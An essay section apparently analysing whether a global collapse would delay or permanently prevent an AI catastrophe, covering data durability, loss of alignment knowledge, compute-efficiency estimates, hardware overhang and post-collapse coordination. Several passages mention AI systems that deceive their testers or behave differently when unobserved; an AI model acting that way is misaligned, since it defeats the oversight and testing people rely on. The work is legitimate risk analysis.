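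Metals might even be easier to obtain than before. Copper ore is usually less than 1% copper, while old wiring is almost pure. But the supply of scrap would shrink as steel rusted, falling buildings buried their contents, and some metal was lost each time people melted it down. A society that recovered within a century could rely on scrap for a while, but if recovery took a thousand years, much less would be left and people would have to mine poorer ores with simple tools.

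Resource shortages would therefore probably slow recovery rather than prevent it. If they doubled the length of every stage, a 200-year recovery would take 400 years. Shortages would matter more after a second or third collapse, because each recovery would use up more of the remaining resources.

Climate is a more plausible permanent obstacle. When Rodriguez published her draft, she said she thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than she once had, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Such warming would last for hundreds of thousands of years.

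### How long would the delay be in each case?

These ranges are judgements based on the evidence above. Each gives the time from the collapse to the first new chips good enough to train large AI models.

| Case | Likely delay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year setback | 5 to 20 years | A new fab takes three or four years even with every supplier working. EUV took about 13 years from prototype to mass production, but DUV might be enough. |
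| Hundred-year setback | 70 to 500 years | The original path from the technology of 1926 took a century. Books would shorten it, and a small population or scarce fuel would lengthen it. |
| Non-recovery | No end | Some obstacle would have to last as long as humanity does. |

The lower end of the first range is based on the grid returning within about two years and engineers having preserved many of their machines. The upper end of the second range would be too low if survivors lost farming as well as industry. In that case, estimates by Jehn and Rodriguez suggest that recovery could take thousands of years.

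### What would end the risk from AI for good?

A collapse would keep advanced AI away permanently only if the chance of recovery stayed at or very near zero for as long as people existed. Humanity could have a very long time to recover, since the fossil record suggests that the yearly chance of a natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. Even if people without industry had only a 1% chance of rebuilding it in any given century, the chance that they would still be without it after 100,000 years would be 0.99^1000, or less than 1 in 20,000.

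A recovered civilization might also ban advanced AI forever or learn to build it safely, but then the ban or the safety work would have ended the danger, and today's civilization could in principle do either without collapsing first. The collapse itself can permanently remove the danger only by causing extinction or preventing recovery. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the death toll reaches somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 alive.

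Both outcomes are existential catastrophes by the usual definition, which *Extinction of the human species* also uses. Few people who worry about AI think thousands of centuries of village life would be as good as anything an advanced civilization could achieve, because much of what they fear losing is the future that technology could make possible. Someone who did think so could deny that non-recovery is an existential catastrophe. By the usual definition, though, a collapse could permanently rule out an AI catastrophe only by being an existential catastrophe itself.

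## What knowledge of AI and of AI safety would survive?

Most knowledge of AI would survive a ten-year setback. After a hundred-year setback, people would have whatever their ancestors had put on paper or film, and a general memory that AI had once worked. In both cases, the knowledge needed to build AI would probably survive better than the knowledge needed to make it safe.

MacAskill is pessimistic about how much alignment knowledge would survive a collapse. He was writing about collapses that come after people have aligned advanced AI, but most of his reasons apply to earlier ones too. Most alignment research exists only in digital form, and digital storage decays when nobody maintains it. Even an intact file is useless without a computer that can run it, and modern software depends on layers of other software, some of which will not start without authorization from a company's server.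 Researchers also rely on tacit knowledge, such as which training methods worked in practice and why others failed. MacAskill expects that a collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people would kill most of these researchers and leave the rest busy trying to survive.

Several people who replied to his essay were more hopeful. One pointed out that a file can outlast any device that holds it, much as DNA outlasts individual bodies, because people can copy a few gigabytes of papers to a new device at almost no cost. Another thought the most important algorithms would fit in a small book, if readers were willing to work hard to fill in the details. Matt Putz, who has worked on AI safety at the European AI Office, expected historians and investors to search hard for lost knowledge. An investor who knew which technologies had succeeded the first time could make a fortune.

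Putz thinks these searchers might well manage to read old hard drives, especially once their own technology was close to advanced AI. This is a good answer to the worry about obsolete equipment, because anyone about to train a large model already has computers and could probably build a machine to read an old drive. But the searchers could not recover data that had physically disappeared, so their success would depend heavily on how long storage lasts.

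### How long would the records last?

SSDs, the fast drives in laptops and data centers, store data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away while the power is off. Under the industry standard described in Intel (2012), a consumer drive that has reached its wear limit must keep its data for a year without power at 30 °C, and a data center drive for three months at 40 °C. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* therefore advises customers to switch their systems back on after two months.

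These are minimums for worn drives. Intel estimated that its lightly used consumer drives would keep data for 3.5 to more than 25 years, though newer drives pack more data into each memory cell and may not keep it as long. Cool storage helps only partly, because charge leaks in two ways. By Intel's formula, one kind of leak is about 16 times slower at 20 °C than at 40 °C. The other hardly depends on temperature and could by itself destroy data in a worn data center drive in about seven months.

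Hard drives store data magnetically and keep it longer, but their moving parts can seize. The Government of Canada's *Electronic media collections care for small museums and archives* roughly estimates that they last 2 to 5 years. But according to Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024), only about a fifth of the 1990s hard drives that clients ask the archiving company Iron Mountain to work on are unreadable, so most have lasted roughly 30 years. These drives are not a random sample, and the company makes money from worried owners.

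If each drive had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, three copies would all fail less than 1% of the time. But copies kept together often fail together. An Iron Mountain manager told Mix about projects that arrived with a main drive and a backup, both in new cases, where neither drive worked.

Magnetic tape, which many companies use for backups, lasts 10 to 30 years according to CLIR's *Life Expectancy*. Mix reports that tests by the Library of Congress and Fujifilm suggest some audio tapes that still play today could stay playable for up to 100 years. Data tape is much denser and may not last as long.

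Film and paper are far more durable. Black-and-white polyester film should last more than 500 years in proper storage, according to NEDCC's *Microfilm and Microfiche*, and people can read it with only a light and a magnifying lens. Most paper made since the mid-1800s deteriorates within a human lifetime, according to the library federation IFLA, while permanent paper should last several hundred years. Recent books are more durable than older ones. The Library of Congress says that American books that meet the permanence standard have probably used long-lasting alkaline paper since the 1990s.

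The table applies these figures to storage that nobody maintains. The entries are judgements, and they assume a dry building.

| Storage | After 10 years | After 100 years | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Some lightly used drives readable | Blank | Computer |
| Hard drive | Most readable | Very few readable, if any | Computer, perhaps with repairs to the drive |
| Data tape | Many readable | Few readable, if any | Matching tape drive and computer |
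| Archival microfilm | Intact | Intact | Light and a lens |
| Book on permanent paper | Intact | Intact | Light |

Copying digital files from device to device would work well in a ten-year setback. A hundred-year setback would probably include decades with no working computers, so the copying would stop. People would then depend on records kept on film and paper.

### What is in the Arctic Code Vault?

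The best-known attempt to preserve software for centuries is in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, 250 meters deep in the permafrost. On 2 February 2020 the code-hosting company GitHub copied every active public project on its site. Its partner Piql wrote the resulting 21 TB of data to 186 reels of archival film, and GitHub wants the archive to last a thousand years (GitHub, 2020). Most of the data is compressed and stored as QR codes, so readers will need a camera and a computer. Each reel also has a guide in ordinary writing that explains how to recover the data (GitHub, *Arctic Code Vault*). The company later added the text of Wikipedia and a "Tech Tree", a set of human-readable works about computers and the technologies behind them (GitHub, *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*).

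The snapshot's date seriously limits what the vault preserves about AI, because GitHub took it a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and almost three years before ChatGPT. The vault should contain early code for the network design behind today's language models. It probably also has the code OpenAI published in 2019 for training a language model on human preferences, an early version of what is now a standard alignment method. It lacks most trained models, because the snapshot left out binary files larger than 100 KB except from popular projects.

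### Would AI models themselves survive?

The AI systems most likely to survive a collapse are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K2, in 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up about 1 TB and fits on a single ordinary disk.

Running the model at normal speed takes two servers with eight GPUs each, but a single computer could run it slowly by reading the parameters from a disk. Reading all trillion parameters at 5 GB a second would take 200 seconds, so a model that used every parameter for each word would produce about one word every three minutes. Kimi K2 and many other large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word, so they would be faster.

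Having many copies can make up for poor storage. If each copy has only a 0.1% chance of still being readable when somebody looks for it, and copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* copies survives is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is over 99.99% for 10,000 copies but only about 5% for 50. These numbers are invented, but popular open models exist in many thousands of copies, while companies keep their private models in a few data centers and probably encrypt them, so a surviving file might be useless without the key. After a century, even a huge number of copies might not help, because nearly all of them would be on drives that decay in the same way.

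Someone who wanted a model to last for centuries could put it on film. At the average of 0.11 TB per reel in GitHub's Arctic vault, a 1 TB model would need about nine reels. It might need several times as many if that average is based on the size of the data before compression, because weights hardly compress. Paper would be impractical, since the weights would fill about a million books at 3,000 characters per page and one character per byte.

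A surviving model would be useful as a reference work as well as a tool. Its training data would have included textbooks, code and research papers, so it could explain a good deal about how to build AI and something about how to align it. It would make mistakes on both subjects, and people who had never worked on AI would struggle to spot them.

### How much would it help to know the methods?

If survivors had lost the models but still knew how to train them, they could make new ones with surprisingly little hardware. This is based on a rough calculation, not a published estimate.

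OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Developers have since found ways to get the same performance with less computing. If the amount needed fell threefold every year, then after three years it would be 27 times smaller, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. An H100 accelerator can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The time that 1,000 of them would need is

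2 × 10^25 / (3^3 × 1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 million seconds,

which is about three weeks. The servers would draw about 1.25 MW, still within reach of a small hydroelectric plant.

The efficiency rate is the least certain number here. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

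| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| 1.8 times | 3.4 × 10^24 | 14 weeks |
| 3 times | 7.4 × 10^23 | 3 weeks |
| 5.3 times | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4 days |

The actual saving could fall outside this range. Epoch AI's data ends in 2023, and some improvements help only in very large training runs. Others depend on training text that bigger models produced, and survivors might not have that text.

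Ordinary text would take up little space. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 7 × 10^23 operations would be enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text would take up 16 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

The result would match the best AI of early 2023, which is far from advanced AI. Soon after a collapse, few people would have reason to do this, since they could use better existing open-weight models. But the calculation gives an idea of how much the methods help. At the threefold yearly rate, people who knew three more years of methods could do the same work in the same time with 1/27 of the chips.

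### What would be lost with the people?

The main algorithms would plausibly fit in a small book. nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a small language model with two main files of about 300 lines each, which would fill perhaps a dozen printed pages. However, nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a software library with millions of lines of code, and PyTorch relies on Nvidia's software to control the chips. Rebuilders with different chips would have to write their own versions of all this software. They would have a clear description of what it had to do, but writing it could still take a large team many years.

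People rebuilding AI would also lack tacit knowledge. Fogbank, a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, shows how quickly such knowledge can disappear. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and decided to make more about a decade later. By then, few records or experienced workers remained, and the first new batches did not work properly. Engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the workers had not known was important. Even a rich country with its industry intact took several years to recover the process. AI developers may also rely on details they have never noticed, such as quirks in how they filter their data.

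Alignment is more exposed to this kind of loss because so few people work on it. As a rough guess, suppose 100,000 people can train large models and 1,000 specialize in alignment. If a collapse killed 99% of people at random, 1,000 of the first group and 10 of the second would survive. The 1,000 could probably form a few working teams, but the 10 might never find one another, and each would know only part of the field. Actual deaths would not be random. Many alignment researchers live in or near San Francisco and London, so most of them might survive or die depending on what happened to those two cities.

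In a ten-year setback, most AI researchers and engineers would survive, but their skills would fade. An engineer who spent ten years repairing water pumps would need time to relearn AI work. The best-trained people might also be the hardest to spare from the recovery, since anyone who can keep a large computer cluster running could probably help restore a power grid.

### Why does the balance between capability and safety matter?

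More surviving knowledge would not necessarily make the second attempt safer. One person who replied to MacAskill suggested comparing the loss of alignment knowledge with the loss of AI knowledge in general. This is more useful than asking only how much alignment knowledge would survive, because the danger comes from people being able to build advanced AI before they can align it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that rebuilders with computers but no records would take 40 years to build advanced AI and 45 years to learn how to align it. For 5 dangerous years, they would have advanced AI without knowing how to align it. If they instead inherited good records of how to build AI but almost nothing about safety, they might build advanced AI in 10 years and learn to align it in 35, since having systems to study would speed up the safety work too. They would solve alignment 10 years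 sooner than in the first case, but the dangerous period would grow to 25 years.

Without any special effort, capability knowledge would probably survive better than safety knowledge, because many more people have it and it is in more textbooks, courses and public code. The most important lesson about capability is that a large enough network, trained on enough text, becomes good at a wide range of tasks. That is short enough that people could pass it on by word of mouth. The basic lesson about safety, that such a system may pursue aims its makers never intended, is just as short, but it doesn't explain how to prevent the problem.

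The search for old knowledge could make the imbalance worse. Putz notes that investment in AI might come earlier the second time, because everyone would know that it had paid off. Those investors would presumably look first for whatever had made money. Fewer people would pay for safety knowledge, at least until something went wrong.

The leading AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, but they publish a good deal of their safety research. If a collapse killed their staff and destroyed their data centers, their newest training methods might be lost while their safety papers survived in thousands of downloaded copies. Safety knowledge would then be less far behind knowledge of how to build AI, but it would probably still be behind, because rebuilders could make a great deal of progress with older public methods and would have to work out which safety results still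 applied to the systems they were building.

### Would safety methods come back on their own?

Some safety methods would probably return along with AI itself. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that many current alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable, so anyone who rediscovered one would probably rediscover the other. The commenter's example was methods based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

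Even a company that cared only about sales would have good reason to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback again. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. This makes a chatbot much more useful, as well as less likely to give harmful answers.

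Other safety work has less commercial value. Customers do not usually pay a company to find out whether its model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or to trace how the model reaches its answers. Rebuilders might develop such tests only after an accident. The commenter also acknowledged that nobody knows whether today's alignment techniques will work on systems much more capable than people. If they do not, advanced AI would need different methods from the ones rebuilders are most likely to rediscover.

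The person who proposed comparing the two kinds of loss also wondered whether keeping capability knowledge might be more important than keeping alignment knowledge, assuming that a shortage of computing power would set the pace of AI development. If rebuilders had to wait decades for good chips, knowing the best algorithms would not bring advanced AI forward by much, but that knowledge would let safety researchers train small models early and study how they go wrong, instead of working from theory.

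This argument is much weaker if computing power is not the main constraint. In a ten-year setback, millions of old accelerators might still work, and better methods would reduce the number a project needed, as in the GPT-4 example, so capability knowledge would bring the danger closer. The argument is more convincing for a hundred-year setback, because there would be no old accelerators and the first new chips would be scarce and slow. Even then, each improvement in methods would let rebuilders build something dangerous with less advanced chipmaking.

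### Should someone print the safety research?

MacAskill proposes storing the main findings of alignment research, along with general scientific knowledge, on paper, microfilm or etched metal in many places. He also suggests refuges that could preserve skills as well as records, and perhaps durable copies of aligned AI systems, though he thinks these would be technically difficult. When a commenter asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them safely, he replied that this could be very cheap and very cost-effective. Another commenter had already made a related downloadable archive but had not updated it for a couple of years.

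Printing a thousand papers would cost little. At 30 pages each, they would come to 30,000 pages, or about 100 thick volumes. At 5 cents a page, one set would cost $1,500 and 100 sets $150,000, before binding, shipping and the wages of whoever chose the papers. Permanent paper would cost somewhat more. Libraries on every continent could each take a set, which would protect the collection better than keeping it in a single vault.

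One person who replied to MacAskill doubted that such archives would make much difference. He found it hard to imagine a civilization failing to recover because it lacked today's insights, and he expected hard drives and ordinary books to last through a setback of less than a century. He is probably right about general science, since libraries hold millions of books on it. But alignment is a newer subject with few books, and much of its best work has appeared only online. An archive of that work would add little after a ten-year setback, when the researchers and their laptops would still be around, and much more after a hundred-year one.

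The choice of papers would affect the balance between capability and safety. Many alignment papers explain how to train the systems they study, so a complete collection would also be a manual for building AI. An editor could prioritize work that helps little with capability, such as descriptions of how systems deceived their testers, methods for detecting this, and accounts of safety techniques that failed. Researchers rarely publish their failures in full, so somebody would have to interview them. The interviews would also preserve some of the tacit knowledge that MacAskill expects to be lost.

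The archive would need an introduction, like the Tech Tree in the Arctic vault, for readers who had never seen a neural network. It would also need regular updates, because a collection printed in 2020 would have missed almost everything people have learned about aligning modern language models. An archive from 2026 could become outdated just as quickly if industry did not collapse. The archive would also be less useful if rebuilders developed a very different kind of AI, though they would be more likely to copy the old designs if records of them survived.

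## Would a delay in itself make AI safer?

A delay in itself would probably not make AI much safer. It helps only if people use the time to learn how to align AI or to improve the institutions that will govern it. A global industrial collapse would stop most of that work, whereas most of it could continue during a deliberate slowdown.

### Risks that accumulate and risks of a single transition

Some risks grow for as long as people face them. An asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Other risks come from a single change, such as building the first advanced AI, and waiting longer to make that change does not in itself make it more or less dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks. According to the EA Forum's *State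 vs. step risk*, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step risk. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks transition risks, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also uses that term.

Suppose the accumulating risk is *s* per year and the transition risk is *p*. The chance of surviving *t* years of waiting and then the transition is

(1 − *s*)^*t* × (1 − *p*).

If *p* stays the same, every year of waiting makes this chance smaller. Delay helps only if *p* falls fast enough to compensate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a model by Binder in which the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has dropped to the level of the accumulating risk. In the formula, 1 − *p* is then growing by a fraction *s* each year.

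### How much is a year of delay worth?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quantifies this trade-off by estimating how likely an existential catastrophe would have been if somebody had built superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field) in 2022. Ord had estimated a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, but he assumed that people would work hard to prevent it. With no alignment research, the chance might be 90% or more. The paper's estimate for 2022 is 50%, with a guess that each year of alignment research lowers this by about 1 percentage point, so alignment would take roughly 50 years to solve.

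Waiting exposes humanity to other risks for longer. Ord estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, and that natural hazards are less dangerous still. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the assumed gain from a year of research. If there were no other dangers, delaying superintelligence for a thousand years would add only about 3 percentage points to the total risk.

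The dangers of other new technologies weaken the case for delay. Using Ord's figures, the analysis puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and from other or unforeseen man-made dangers at about 8% per century, close to his figure for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive these dangers, so building it first might mean facing one dangerous transition instead of several. Delay therefore helps if the other risks are low or falling, but may hurt if they are rising or already higher than the risk from AI. Even at 8% per century, though, a year of waiting adds less than a tenth as much risk as a year of research is supposed to remove. Waiting for centuries would still be unwise, according to the analysis, because alignment research would probably bring diminishing gains while other dangerous technologies kept arriving.

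The 50% and the 1 point a year are one person's guesses, described in the analysis as very uncertain. The conclusion could still hold if both numbers were far off, but it depends completely on research continuing during the delay. The table applies the same guesses to a collapse.

| Delay | Alignment research | Risk accumulated while waiting | Risk when people build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
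| None | None | 0% | 50% |
| Deliberate slowdown of 10 years | Continues at the usual pace | 0.03% | 40% |
| Collapse, 10 years | Stops, but people forget nothing | 0.03% | 50% |
| Collapse, 100 years | Stops, but people forget nothing | 0.3% | 50% |
| Collapse, 100 years | Stops, and people lose all earlier results | 0.3% | 90% |

The last row is too pessimistic if rebuilders repeated the lost research before building superintelligence. But in that case the research would have made AI safer, not the hundred-year delay before it.

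The accumulated risks in the table may be too low, because Ord was estimating risks to today's civilization. In his post at GiveWell, Nick Beckstead warned that a second catastrophe could wipe out humanity during a long stall in scientific progress. People might still use existing weapons even if they could no longer invent new ones. Colin Rust pointed out in the comments that crises tend to cluster, since one can cause another. If the yearly risk were ten times as high after a collapse, a hundred-year delay would add a risk of about 3%.

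A collapse would also hold back other dangerous technologies, which removes one of the main arguments against delaying AI. But the technologies might come back in a different order. Genetic engineering probably needs a much smaller industrial base than advanced chipmaking, so a recovering civilization could face engineered pandemics long before it had any AI to help fight them.

### Would people use the time to prepare?

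Beckstead considered whether a delay might help because a catastrophe could set back industry more than science and social progress. Civilization would then be more mature by the time it could build advanced AI.

Beckstead doubted that the benefit of a delay would outweigh the harm, for two reasons. First, it is very hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, because nobody knows what work it will require or which parts of that work others will neglect. Most preparation gets easier as the technology comes closer. Second, a catastrophe could easily worsen the character of the people and institutions in charge, which matters whatever the technology turns out to be.

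Soeren Mindermann replied that extra time might improve those people and institutions. Beckstead accepted this but doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress, because it could damage whatever had been driving both. His best guess was that civilization was on course to be reasonably well prepared for the dangers ahead, which made him uneasy about "rocking the boat."

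Mindermann was right that institutions can improve, but his argument holds only if they improve while people are still struggling to restore industry. Beckstead's answer depends on his confidence in the path civilization was on in 2015. Someone who thinks AI companies are now moving recklessly will be less confident and see less to lose from a disruption.

Beckstead's claim that early preparation is hard has held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei says that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to defend the speed of past development, but Bostrom makes a similar assumption. In Bostrom's model, safety research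 makes moderate progress before advanced AI exists, then very rapid progress for a few weeks or months once researchers can test the real system. Progress stays fast for about another year, then slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

If this is right, time is most valuable just before and just after advanced AI becomes possible. A hundred-year setback would add the least valuable kind of time, because nobody would have an AI system to study for most of it. A ten-year setback would be somewhat better, because a few researchers could examine surviving models.

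Bostrom also finds that when safety progress is very slow, it is usually better to launch advanced AI sooner, because waiting achieves so little. The exception is when the danger is extremely high and hardly falling, in which case never launching is best in his model. These results are based on the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of old age or disease while waiting for medical advances that AI might bring. By that standard, a hundred-year setback would be almost entirely a loss, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept a much longer delay if it made AI safer.

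### How would a deliberate slowdown differ?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly, without halting training, while outside evaluators with employee-like access check their safety practices. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful company operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

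Alignment research needs working data centers and people who can work on it full time. In a collapse, those people might be growing food or repairing pumps instead. Even if a tenth of the research continued through a ten-year setback, the world would get only as much as one year of research at its earlier pace. That is no more than the low end of what Amodei hopes to gain without a collapse.

Other researchers think a year or two is far too short. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November, Amodei again rejected a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but called for laws to limit the speed of AI development. One of his suggestions is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to help build the next one.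 In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China to delay that long, because its lead over China is much shorter.

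A ten-year setback could delay AI by about as long as the 2040 plan would. Lifland wants the plan's delay so that people can work out, with high confidence, how to build advanced AI safely. He and Amodei disagree about how many years of research that requires, but a collapse would provide very few.

Collapse has one advantage over a voluntary slowdown. Nobody could cheat by secretly training a large model, because they would not have the chips or electricity. This would matter most to someone who believed that governments would never agree to slow down. But the AI race could start again as soon as the power came back, unless people had used the delay to reach an agreement.

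### Would AI return gradually or suddenly?

A common objection to pausing AI is that chips would keep improving in the meantime. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chipmakers carry on as usual, so when the ban ends, companies can train models with far more computing power than before. People call this unused computing power a hardware overhang. AI might then advance extremely fast, or even jump, until it caught up with the earlier trend.

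The jump in computing power after a delay could be large. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one person imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three new generations of chips. If each generation were four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing at the end. It is less clear how much of the lost progress companies would recover. *Cruxes for overhang* gives a range from catching up completely to resuming at the old rate, and *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no examples in other industries.

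Cheap computing could also let more organizations build dangerous AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that small projects may be unable to afford safety teams and are harder for inspectors to find. More competitors would also make it harder to agree on limits.

A collapse would reverse the overhang, because algorithms would outlast hardware and rebuilders would know how to do far more than their machines allowed. If methods improve threefold each year, as in the GPT-4 example, getting the same result with 2026 methods takes only 1/243 as much computing as with 2021 methods. Rebuilders would therefore probably get much better AI from their first new chips than people originally got from similar chips.

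The return could still be gradual, because a chip factory increases its output over months and years, and large data centers take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time it needs to expand, even with industry intact. Rebuilders who began training models as soon as they had chips would produce steadily better systems and could learn from each one before building the next, though progress would probably still be faster than the first time.

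AI could return more abruptly after a ten-year setback. If most stored accelerators still worked, restoring power to a few large data centers might bring AI back to its 2026 level within months. Progress could then slow until factories made enough new chips. A sudden return to familiar systems would be less dangerous than a jump to unfamiliar ones, but if theorists had improved the algorithms in the meantime, the first restored systems could be more capable than any before the collapse.

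After a hundred-year setback, AI would return suddenly if people had built powerful computers for other purposes before they took up AI again. Something similar happened the first time, when companies developed graphics chips for video games and researchers later used them to train AI. If somebody rediscovered the old training methods when powerful hardware was already plentiful, developers could skip many of the weaker systems that people learned from the first time. A long gap between the return of powerful computers and the return of AI is unlikely if people remember that AI once worked, because investors would have good reason to look for the methods early.

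Scarce chips would make large AI projects easier for others to monitor in the early years of recovery, because only a few governments or companies could afford one. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this advantage by letting smaller projects achieve the same results.

### What would the delay achieve in each case?

A ten-year delay would probably change the danger only slightly. In the best outcome, a small group of researchers keeps studying surviving models while nobody can train better ones. The group might make real progress, since it would have systems to test and no new releases to keep up with. In a worse outcome, researchers lose a decade of practice, and companies restart their old data centers before anyone has rebuilt the safety teams.

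A hundred-year setback would provide far more time, but most of it would be useless for alignment research, and the rebuilders might have to repeat much of the earlier work. The setback could still lead to safer AI if the values and institutions that emerged after the collapse made society wiser or more cooperative than it is today, but they could also turn out worse.

If humanity never recovered, it would never face the transition to advanced AI, but its cumulative risk from natural catastrophes would keep growing. Ord estimates the natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of suffering a natural existential catastrophe within about 690,000 years. Without industry, people could not deflect an asteroid, and they would have no AI to help them find one.

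## Would a recovering civilization coordinate better or worse over AI?

A recovering civilization would probably find it somewhat harder to coordinate over AI than people do today, mainly because a collapse would make war more likely and reduce trust. Coordination here means that the governments and companies able to build advanced AI agree on limits and keep to them. The evidence is weak, and today's coordination is so poor that survivors could match it without doing very well.

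### How well do people coordinate now?

In late 2026, most coordination over AI is voluntary. Leading American AI companies have signed an accord with the White House, but it isn't legally binding. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, but no treaty limits how capable a system either country may build. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Neither the accord nor the dialogue includes the legal speed limits that Amodei has called for.

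The present situation also has advantages that a collapse could destroy. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so an agreement would need few signatures. Researchers in rival countries can read each other's papers, and in many countries journalists and outside experts can criticize AI companies in public. Brian Tomasik, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, notes in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Second World War.

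### Why might a collapse make coordination worse?

Tomasik thinks most large catastrophes would make war more likely, and that war is a major risk factor for a reckless race to build advanced AI. War leads governments to fund new technology and makes them more willing to take risks to get it first. It also creates hostility that makes cooperation difficult.

His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the United States spent about $26 billion in 2013 dollars on the Manhattan Project and employed more than 130,000 people on it. India developed its weapons after a conflict with China, Pakistan began its programme after a war with India in 1971, and Israel built its own while in conflict with its neighbours.

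A country that had just lost its industry could not repeat the Manhattan Project, which relied on American factories working at full capacity. A war soon after a collapse would therefore be unlikely to start an AI race at once. But a race could start later if the hostility lasted until people could make chips again. The hostility would probably last through a ten-year setback, because many of the people who had fought the war would still be in charge. After a hundred years, the old enemies might no longer exist as countries, though new enemies could have taken their place.

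More broadly, William MacAskill expects a global culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas, as he writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He gives no historical evidence for this judgement. One possible reason, given by Tomasik, is that people living in hardship or fear have less energy to spare for the suffering of others.

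Even a modest loss of trust could change whether governments build AI carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival governments each choose to be careful or to rush. Each gets 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the careful one gets 0. If a government thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is *q*, it can expect 3*q* points from being careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from rushing. Being careful is better only if *q* is above 50%. If a collapse lowered *q* from 60% to 40% for both governments, both would start to rush, although both would prefer that neither did.

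In a post at GiveWell, Nick Beckstead worries that an authoritarian government could take hold during a long recovery and then use advanced technology to make its power permanent. He also thinks that if less capable scientists built a superintelligence for such a government in a violent world, the risk of misalignment would be much higher than under today's more favourable conditions.

One of Beckstead's examples shows how secrecy can defeat an agreement. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program. It continued the program after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and other governments took years to learn how large it was. An AI project would be harder to hide, at least while it needed a large data center.

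A more hopeful argument is that a very violent society could not rebuild advanced industry. Tomasik credits a version of this to Simon Knutsson, who suggested that survivors could colonize space only if they cooperated instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik replied that they might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to their own group but not to outsiders. His reply applies well to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were each peaceful enough at home to run enormous research programmes, which they used to compete with each other.

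### Would democracy return?

MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. He would therefore expect fewer democracies to emerge after a catastrophe that destroyed the existing ones. The most detailed reply is OscarD's *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026), which responds to MacAskill and Beckstead point by point and concludes that both are too confident.

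The forum post *odds of recovering values after collapse* usefully distinguishes the chance that technology recovers from the chance that good values and political systems recover once technology has. Only the latter matters for the safety of a second attempt at developing AI, because without the technology there would be no second attempt. What matters is therefore the kind of society that would be running the chip factories, and most of the societies in between could be much worse without affecting AI.

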